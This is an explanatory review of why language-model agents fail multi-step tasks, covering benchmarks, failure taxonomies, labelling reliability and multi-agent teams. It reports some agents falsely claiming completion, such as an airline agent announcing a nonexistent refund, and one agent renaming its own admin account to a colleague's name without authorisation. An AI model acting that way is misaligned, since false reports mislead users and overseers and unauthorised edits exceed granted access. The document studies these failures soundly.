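# Why Language Model Agents Fail on Multi-Step Tasks

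## What counts as a failed run, and what counts as its cause?

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work. Agents still fail at many multi-step tasks, and since about 2025 several research groups have studied step-by-step records of failed attempts, sorted the failures into kinds and tried to identify their causes. Most of their results are percentages, which are often hard to compare because the groups count different things. One group counts missing files, another counts the mistakes that led to the missing files, and a third counts the times an agent told its user that a missing file was there.

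### The loop and the checker

A language model on its own produces only text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model has chosen, observes the result and repeats. The software that runs this loop is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. It gives the model a list of tools and executes the model's calls to them. *SkVM* (2026) notes that the scaffold also controls how much of the earlier conversation fits into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Designs vary, but *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that seven use a plain sequence of thought, action and observation as their main control structure.

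A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the full record of that run, with every message, action and tool result in order. Any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The people who build a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) also write a checker for each task, a program that inspects the result and returns pass or fail. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks, gives the agent a written instruction and an isolated computer environment, then runs tests on the environment's final state. The agent gets no credit for sensible intermediate steps or for its own account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

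Some benchmarks check more than the final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, also checks whether the agent took the right actions in the right order and avoided forbidden ones. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a personal computer, grades them against a list of criteria and counts a task as perfect only if every criterion passes. Under this strict test, an agent that misses one item out of ten fails, and so does an agent that did nothing.

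A run can also be marked as failed because of an error in the checker. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. A researcher then read through the details and found that the checker rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could have reproduced certain results exactly. The score rose to 95% after those bugs were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Most of the original failures in that test had little to do with the model's ability.

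### A shared folder in the wrong place

Even when the checker is right that a run failed, its verdict doesn't identify the cause. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs on Terminal-Bench, gives a short example. The task, "acl-permissions-inheritance", is to create a folder at `/srv/shared` for a research group and set rules for who may use it. The agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a light scaffold called MiniSWE, began with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, which uses the program `sudo` to create the folder with administrator rights. It got the message `sudo: not found`, which means that the computer has no program of that name.

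The agent instead wrote that it did not seem to have sudo privileges, and from then on it behaved like a user without permission. It tried a location under `/tmp`, said it was blocked, and then created the folder in its own home directory, where it set the owner, group and access rules. A final check showed that all the rules were in place on that folder, at `/root/srv/shared`.

But `/root` is the administrator's home directory, so the agent already had administrator rights and didn't need `sudo`. Its second command, `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, produced further evidence of this. A shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds, so the second `sudo` error could appear only because the agent had created the folder it believed it could not create.

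Three terms help describe this failure. The symptom is the visible problem, which here is that the access rules are on a folder in the wrong place. The decisive error is the one that, in view of the whole trajectory, determined that the run would fail. Zhao and colleagues place it in the agent's inference from "sudo is missing" to "permission denied". The decisive error need not be the first error in a run, and here it was not, since the first call to `sudo` did no harm. The root cause is what led to the decisive error, in this case an assumption that the agent could have checked but didn't. Zhao and colleagues call such errors epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for this run, because the agent set up the access rules without trouble once it had a folder to put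 them on.

Distinguishing the symptom from the cause affects which repair an engineer chooses. The agent already had the exact path, but an engineer who saw only the symptom might add a prompt reminder to use it. A better repair would make the agent check which account it is using before it gives up on a location.

The root cause of a failure cannot always be identified. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 working sessions between software developers and coding agents. Ordinary work has no checker to detect failures, so they counted breakdowns that the developer corrected or objected to in the conversation, which excludes any that the developer fixed without comment. They could not determine the cause of 27% of these breakdowns because the log contained no reliable evidence of it.

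### Five kinds of failure, on different levels

Five kinds of failure come up again and again in this literature.

- A capability gap means that the agent lacks the knowledge or skill that the task needs. It may not know a tool, or it may choose a reasonable plan and be unable to carry it out.
- Context loss means that the agent no longer uses instructions, facts or results from earlier in the run. Tang and colleagues describe agents that deleted a file the developer had asked them to keep. The model may have overlooked the earlier text, or the scaffold may have cut it.
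- Misread instructions range from a wrong guess at a vague request to a breach of a clear rule. In one case a developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons to move between pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever.
- Stopping at the wrong time includes premature termination, where the agent ends the run before the task is complete although it could have continued. It also includes the reverse, where the agent carries on after the work is finished.
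- False claims of completion are statements that the task is done when it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has paid a refund of $686 to their card while the database holds no record of one. Advani calls this false success. An overclaim is a close relative: the agent reports work, such as a test, that its own trajectory shows it never did.

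These five categories describe different kinds of things. A capability gap or a loss of context is a cause. Stopping early is a behaviour that may have many causes, and a false claim is a report about the run. Misread instructions are harder to classify. Tang and colleagues list "misread developer intent" as a symptom and trace 44% of such episodes to a request that omitted something important, while Zhao and colleagues treat the neglect of a stated requirement as a root cause.

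One run can show several kinds of failure. In the folder case, the agent put the folder in the wrong place because of an assumption it hadn't checked. Near the end, it also reported that it had set up the shared directory, although the folder it had set up was not the one in the instruction. Some researchers design their tests to measure different kinds of failure separately. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in simulated physical spaces, scores reaching the goal separately from reporting completion. This distinguishes agents that report success too early from agents that reach the goal but never report it.

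Whether the published shares add up to 100% depends on the labelling rule. Tang and colleagues let an episode carry several labels, so their symptom shares sum to about 131%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* assigns each failed task exactly one label by a fixed order of precedence, starting with wrong or missing actions, then forbidden actions, then a wrong final state, and so on. Its shares therefore sum to 100%, but a task that failed on both its actions and its final state is counted only under actions. Action mismatch was the largest category for all 16 models tested, and the order of precedence can only have increased its lead.

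### How researchers build a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting failed runs or the errors in them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how one was made. Six experts began by reading 150 trajectories from five multi-agent systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They noted every failure they saw without using predefined categories, a method social scientists call open coding. They kept comparing new notes with old ones, grouped those that described the same thing, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

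Three annotators then independently labelled five trajectories with the draft list to test whether other readers could apply the categories. They discussed every disagreement, then added, merged or redefined categories. After three rounds they had 14 kinds of failure. Tang and colleagues worked in a similar way and merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction", partly because the former appeared in only 0.11% of cases.

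To measure how well two labellers agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who toss coins will also agree about half the time. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is four fifths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than expected by chance.

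The agreement expected by chance depends on how common each label is, so kappa can change a lot even when the raw agreement stays the same. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Because both vets passed nearly every dog, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. Many kinds of agent failure are rare, so kappa can be low for them too, even when annotators usually agree. For this reason, Tang and colleagues report plain percentage agreement, which averaged 78% and isn't comparable to the kappa of 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues report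 for their final rounds.

Paying people to label thousands of long trajectories is too expensive, so most large studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades trajectories. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a trajectory and the definitions of the 14 categories. Its agreement with human experts was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, and rose to 0.77 when they added worked examples to the prompt. Even then, the judge missed 23% of the experts' labels. They then used the judge to label all 1,642 trajectories.

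Zhao and colleagues relied less on their model judge. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then read each failed trajectory and decided every label themselves. They reached a kappa of 0.83 on root causes, although both worked from the same draft. But in the study of developers' sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled all 16,118 episodes. On a sample of 100 that two researchers had also labelled, it matched their agreed answer for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes. Before conferring, the researchers had agreed with each other on 79% of symptoms and 65% of causes. Symptoms are easier to identify than causes for both people and models, so any doubts about the labels matter most for claims about causes.

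### Shares of what?

The studies also use at least five different denominators for their percentages. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed, and found 616 false successes, which is 36% of the failed runs and 6% of all runs. The 36% describes the makeup of the failures, but the 6% is closer to what a company would want to know about its next thousand customers.

| Denominator | Example | How to read it |
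|---|---|---|
| All runs | Advani: false success, 6% | Share of every attempt, successes included |
| Failed runs | Advani: false success, 36% | Share of the attempts that the checker failed |
| Labels | Cemri and colleagues: repeated steps, 15.7% | Share of all failure labels; one run can carry several |
| Episodes | Tang and colleagues: broken developer constraints, 38% | Share of the breakdowns that a developer objected to; one session can hold several |
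| Failed criteria | *MyPCBench*: 323 criteria failed because the agent skipped a required app | A count of grading items; one skipped app can fail several |

The label-based figures are the easiest to misread. Cemri and colleagues present their percentages as the prevalence of each failure across 1,642 trajectories, but one trajectory can carry several labels and the 14 figures sum to almost exactly 100%, so they make sense only as shares of labels. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of the labels and may well have occurred in a far larger share of the runs.

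Researchers also decide which runs to leave out before they count anything. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, drops about 4% of its 6,120 cases because the scaffold broke down or an earlier task had altered the agent's starting records. Zhao and colleagues dropped far more. They planned 5,040 runs, of which 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. They then kept only the tasks they could compare across all combinations of model and scaffold, which left 1,794 runs, 1,184 of them failures. Leaving out broken runs is reasonable when the infrastructure is at fault. But the exclusions also included runs that hit a time limit, and an agent that fails to stop when it should is especially likely to hit one.

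## What goes wrong when agents do office work?

An office task often involves several programs and a conversation or two, so an agent can fail at it in more ways than at a command-line task. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) study such work under controlled conditions. They built a simulated software firm called TheAgentCompany and wrote 175 tasks for agents to do there. Of these, 69 are in software engineering, and most of the others are in human resources, project management, administration, data science or finance.

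### A simulated software firm

The agent has a computer workspace with a web browser, a code editor and a command line. It can open four internal websites: GitLab for the firm's code, ownCloud for shared documents, Plane for tracking tasks, and RocketChat for messages. Each of its simulated colleagues is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks require the agent to ask a colleague for information. In one, the agent fills in part of a US tax form and has to contact the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Xu et al. examined the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found only one run in which the simulation caused a problem.

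Every task has several checkpoints, each worth a number of points. Programs check most of them by inspecting files, websites and chat messages, and 51 tasks also involve an LLM judge. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. To give some credit for unfinished work, Xu and colleagues also calculate a partial score:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

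Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. In one task, the agent had to close a sprint, a fixed period of work on a software project. It moved the unfinished items to the next sprint, notified the people responsible for them and copied the project's code. But it failed to run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and never produced the report. It earned 4 of 8 points, so its partial score was 0.5 × 4/8 = 25%.

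In December 2024, the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks. In a later version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3%, with a partial score of 39.3%. It took about 27 steps and cost about $4 per task. Both results are out of date because much stronger models have since appeared.

The agents did worst at data science, administration and finance, where many of the models completed no tasks. They did better at software engineering. Xu and colleagues say people would probably rank the difficulty the other way round, because the administrative tasks involve things like collecting details from colleagues and entering them in a spreadsheet. They had no human professionals do the tasks, so this ranking is their own estimate. They suggest that AI companies have concentrated on coding, for which public training data is plentiful, while the records of administrative and financial work stay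 inside companies. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Missed replies, pop-ups and shortcuts

Xu and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake from the failed runs. They give no counts, and they looked for mistakes that people rarely make, so their list is a poor guide to which mistakes are most common.

Some agents failed to follow up on what a colleague told them. In one task, the agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next, and Alex recommended Chen Xinyi. A person would then have written to Chen Xinyi, but the agent decided that the task was finished. It had asked the right question and received a clear answer, but it misjudged what the answer meant for the task.

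Agents also had trouble with websites, and tasks that needed ownCloud or the chat had especially low success rates. On ownCloud, a welcome pop-up covers the page until the user clicks a small "x". Agents in OpenHands, a scaffold that reads web pages as text, got stuck there. Agents in OWL RolePlay, a scaffold that works from images of the page, had less trouble with the pop-up but got lost more easily in complicated pages. At least some of these failures therefore depend on how the scaffold presents a page to the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash took about 40 steps per task on average, partly because it sometimes looped or wandered through the websites without a clear aim.

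The last kind of mistake is an invented shortcut, in which an agent that doesn't know how to proceed replaces the hard part of the task with something else. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

### The agent that renamed its own account

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reconstruct a run that appears to be the same case. In their account the agent renamed the account it was itself using. The run went as follows:

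1. The task told the agent to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.
2. The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator. It didn't search the staff directory for Alex. It opened the user administration page and changed the name of its own account to "Alex Turner".
3. It wrote a question addressed to Alex and sent it to a different colleague.
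4. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.
5. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and the account still had its new name.

Only two of the 201 events in this run's log changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename the account. The agent also had no authority to do this, because the task did not permit it to edit the user directory.

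The agent could still have succeeded after the renaming by looking for Alex, but it kept waiting because it believed it had already asked him. It did not act on either of the two results that contained evidence of what had gone wrong.

These errors need different fixes. Limiting the agent's permissions would have prevented the renaming, and limiting how long it could wait would have ended the run sooner, but neither would have helped the agent find Alex. Checking who had received the message would have given the agent a chance to complete the task. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have undone the renaming, because the chat system would still have held the wrong name.

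Xu and colleagues list the shortcut under "Deceiving oneself". But the agent spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting and never reported that the task was done, so it seems unlikely that it was trying to look successful.

### One label for each failed run

Anyone who sorts failed runs has to decide which error to count in a run like this. In *AGENTRX*, by Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), annotators first mark every failure in a trajectory, including those the agent recovers from. They then identify the critical failure, which is the earliest unrecovered failure in the causal chain, and give that step exactly one of nine labels. The critical failure is close to what other researchers call the decisive error.

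Barke and colleagues applied the rule to 170 failed trajectories. Of these, 39 come from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent handles a shop's orders and returns while a language model plays the customer. Another 42 come from Flash, a system of agents that diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services, and 44 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that searches the web and works with files. The remaining 45 come from two earlier collections of failed runs, with tasks that range from software development to mathematics.

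| Critical failure | Customer service (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42 runs) | Web and files (44 runs) | Earlier collections (45 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the output of a tool | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Lacked information that the request left out | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented, altered or dropped information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
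| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Ran into a safety or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Met a system or connection fault | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Misread tool output was the critical failure in 52 of the 170 runs, or 31%, and failure to follow instructions or the plan was critical in another 41, or 24%. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the last column, which account for all but one run. In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, although the data it received showed a different number. Much like the agent that didn't write to Chen Xinyi, it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

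An invalid tool call was critical in only one run, but invalid calls may still be common. A tool usually returns an error message after such a call, which gives the agent a chance to try again, and the rule excludes any failure from which the agent recovers. It also excludes many other failures. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, and about 250 of those do not appear in the table.

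In 45 of the 170 runs (26%), the label attributes the failure at least partly to something outside the agent: missing information, a missing tool, a restriction or a system fault. The share is 41% in customer service. A more capable model would not restore a broken connection, although a more careful one might have asked the customer for the missing details. The mix of causes also varies widely with the type of work. Safety and access restrictions account for a fifth of the critical failures in web and file tasks and none in customer service, so an average over all 170 runs depends heavily on which systems the researchers included.

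The labels look fairly reliable. Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 trajectories and reached an average kappa of 0.89. But the samples are small, so a single run accounts for 2.6 percentage points in the customer-service column.

Labeling the trajectories took more than 60 hours of human work, so Barke and colleagues also built AgentRx, a program that labels them automatically. It derives rules from the tool descriptions, any written company policy and the earlier steps of the run. It checks each step against these rules and passes the violations to an LLM judge. On the customer-service runs, AgentRx found the exact critical step at best 43% of the time and the right label at best 47%. With the judge alone, the figures were about 30% and 31%.

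One of AgentRx's mistakes shows how a late symptom can hide an early cause. In a Magentic-One run, the agent in charge planned the rest of its work on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. The human annotators labelled this as invented information. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety restriction that stopped the agent at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

### Work that a client would refuse

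*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that is much harder to grade than the tasks in simulated offices and test shops, which a program can check. The index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. The index leaves out jobs that require contact with the client or work in a team, so it cannot be used to study the chat failures seen in TheAgentCompany.

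People do all the grading. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional. A design can also look good and still be wrong. Sehwag, one of the researchers, told HCAMag in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that nobody would pay for a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions.

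The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected almost everything, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. As a safeguard, the researchers audited every project the evaluators had marked as successful.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. To find out why the rest failed, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and another produced views of a house whose appearance changed from picture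 to picture.

All four groups describe symptoms, because the evaluators looked at the files the agents delivered and not at how the agents produced them. An agent might deliver an 8-second video because its video tool can't make longer ones, because it lost track of the brief, or because it stopped too early. Mazeika and colleagues believe that many of the failures arose because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building design or playing a game. They don't estimate how many.

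Scores on the index have risen quickly. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Better models only partly explain the rise to 15.8%. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It added a second agent to criticise each deliverable, because the working agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. The first agent then revised the deliverable until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Mazeika and colleagues had found this kind of checking missing and proposed that as an explanation for the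 agents' failures. The Center found that the critic improved results, but gave no figure for how much.

The Center's update gives examples of rejected work but no new breakdown of the reasons for rejection. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good at first, but up close its prongs were crude and rounded. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. These defects are harder to spot than a video being only 8 seconds long, but a few examples cannot show how common they are. The shares from 2025 describe agents that failed on at least 97% of the projects, and there is no reason to expect the same mix of reasons among the 59% that Fable 5.2 failed.

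Subtle defects also make automatic grading harder. The Center built an LLM judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for older models matched the human evaluators' rate. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. To catch the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are weak at that kind of work.

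The Center also found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Length is therefore probably not the main reason agents fail on these projects, although the hours a person needs are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes.

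### Files that disagree with each other

Some office work is difficult because the source material is messy. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks for 35 occupations, based on a survey of the duties workers would most like to hand over to AI. The agent receives a folder of files, some of which may conflict, and has to reconcile them. In one task for reporters, it must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, work out where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities at high risk.

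An LLM judge grades the work against chains of yes-or-no criteria. The agent earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion, so a correct figure that rests on a wrong inference earns nothing. The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. This is the average share of available points, not the share of tasks completed.

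Li and colleagues report scores without sorting the failures by type, but some of their comparisons help narrow down the causes. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half of the tasks, which need no web search, ask for fewer deliverables and contain fewer conflicts between sources. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't show which matters most. Scores also varied with the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in Claude Code and 30.6% in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The model was the same in both, so its knowledge can't explain the gap.

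Li and colleagues pooled runs from different agents and found that 95.4% of the chains were passed in at least one run. This is weak evidence that agents have nearly all the skills they need but fail to combine them in a single run. The researchers had kept only tasks on which the pooled runs passed more than 90% of the chains, which guaranteed a high figure. And because the runs came from different agents, the result doesn't show that any one agent could have passed all of those chains.

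## Why do teams of agents fail?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work together on one task, usually by sending each other messages. Developers build these systems to split up large tasks, so that each agent has less to read, and to let one agent check another's work. ChatDev, a well-known example, imitates a software company. Its agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and they design, code and test a program in a series of two-agent conversations. The same language model can play every role, with a different prompt for each.

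A team of agents can do worse than a single agent. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, gave two programming tasks either to a pair of agents or to one agent working alone. The single agent succeeded more often with every model tested. Success fell further as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Cemri and colleagues found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% in popular open-source teams, but the rates can't be used to rank the teams because each had its own set of tasks.

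### The fourteen modes of MAST

The best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures is Cemri and colleagues' MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Experts developed it by reading 150 trajectories from five systems, and an o1-based judge used it to label 1,642 trajectories from those five and two others. To test whether the taxonomy fit systems it wasn't based on, annotators applied it unchanged to the other two. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.79, not far below the original 0.88.

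The seven systems contribute very unequally to the data. ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, account for 46% of the trajectories. AG2, a toolkit that Cemri and colleagues used mainly for mathematics problems, accounts for another 36%. Three of the systems supplied only 30 trajectories each.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The team breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
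| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and an agent returns to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Conversation reset | The agents restart a conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
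| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its reasoning called for | 13.2% |
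| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before they have reached the goal | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | The agents check the result badly | 9.1% |

These are shares of labels, not of failed runs, and some labels come from successful runs. In a small comparison of ChatDev runs, the judge found an average of 1.0 failure modes per successful run and 1.35 per failed run. Step repetition, the most common label overall, appeared in 20% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. A MAST label therefore marks a problem during a run, and teams often complete the task despite it.

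*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, gives different percentages for the same taxonomy, about 42% for system design and 37% for inter-agent misalignment. These figures appear to come from an earlier version of the study.

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination, not the usual AI safety sense of an agent having goals its developers didn't intend. The group measures coordination only loosely, because its largest mode, the mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur in an agent working alone. Only two of the 14 modes, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they make up 2.75% of the labels. Poor coordination could still cause many of the other failures. Cemri and colleagues point out that when a fact goes missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may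 have lost it from the conversation.

In one of their examples, a supervisor agent needed to log in to a phone account in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent in charge of the phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it on. The supervisor didn't request it, and its logins kept failing.

### A word game and a chess program

Cemri and colleagues' main example of a design failure is ChatDev's attempt to program Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden five-letter word. When prompted for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When given a more explicit prompt, which specified a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, it again used a fixed list and introduced some new errors. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the team is designed to interpret a specification.

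The first result is arguably not a failure, since the original Wordle also takes its words from a fixed list. The second clearly breaks the instruction, but a program without a word list has to get its words elsewhere, such as from an online dictionary, and the underlying model might have failed at that on its own. Without a run in which a single agent receives the same prompt, we can't tell whether the failure came from the team's design or the model's limits.

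Teams of agents can fail because the agents that check the work don't check it thoroughly. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed its review phases because the code compiled, but it had bugs when it ran and couldn't play a proper game. The reviewing agents had never tested it against the rules of chess. MetaGPT's tests for its own chess program confirmed that various pieces could move, but didn't cover the restrictions on how they may move. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents looked only for superficial problems, such as leftover "to do" comments, even when their prompts told them to be thorough.

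A team can also complete its review steps without reviewing anything relevant. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the MAST data in which a team was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted as correct in the next review.

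### Each team fails in its own way

The mix of failures varies widely between systems. AppWorld's team of agents often stopped too early, perhaps because its supervisor had no fixed workflow that defined when the job was finished. OpenManus tended to repeat steps. HyperAgent, a team that fixes software bugs, also repeated steps and checked its work badly.

Cemri and colleagues made a closer comparison by running ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in verification. These results fit the teams' designs, since MetaGPT gives its agents detailed operating procedures, while ChatDev has separate phases for reviewing and testing.

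Liu and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in 851 of the MAST trajectories. They sorted the teams by communication structure: a chain in which each stage passes work to the next, a hub that directs the other agents, or a shared pool of messages that every agent can read. The kinds of failure differed strongly between structures. Agents in chains withheld or ignored information more often than expected, and verification failed more often in teams with a hub.

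However, the data includes only one system for each structure, with ChatDev as the chain, Magentic-One as the hub and MetaGPT as the shared pool. Magentic-One worked on web and file tasks, while the other two wrote programs, so its extra verification failures could come from its structure, its prompts or its tasks. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in additional runs where they varied the structure separately, but they had deliberately injected faults into most of those runs.

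Their study also raises doubts about the labels. They gave the original MAST judge prompt to GPT-5.4, a newer model than o1, and compared its labels with the published ones. Its F1 score was 0.363, where 1 means that a judge finds every published label and adds no others. The score is an average that counts each of the 14 modes equally, so rare modes pull it down, but it is still low.

### Does the design matter more than the model?

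Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't make teams of agents reliable. They compare these teams to human organisations, which can fail badly even when all their members are competent, and conclude that many failures come from how the team is organised. *ToMAS* (2026), which tests how well agents keep track of what other agents know, adopts this view and cites MAST as evidence that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than weaknesses in the model.

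The best evidence for the claim comes from two changes that Cemri and colleagues made to ChatDev while keeping the model the same. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements, so the researchers rewrote the role prompts to let only the more senior agent end a conversation. They also told the tester to look for unusual cases. In a second version, they changed the order of work so that the team could keep revising its program until the chief technology officer confirmed that every review was satisfied.

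| Test | Original team | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

On the programming tasks, the changes raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. Since the model stayed the same, either the original prompts and structure were limiting the team's success or the gains were luck. Luck is a real possibility, because 15.6 points on 32 tasks is only five more successful programs. The larger AG2 test is stronger evidence that prompts matter, since new prompts added about five points with either model, averaged over six repetitions.

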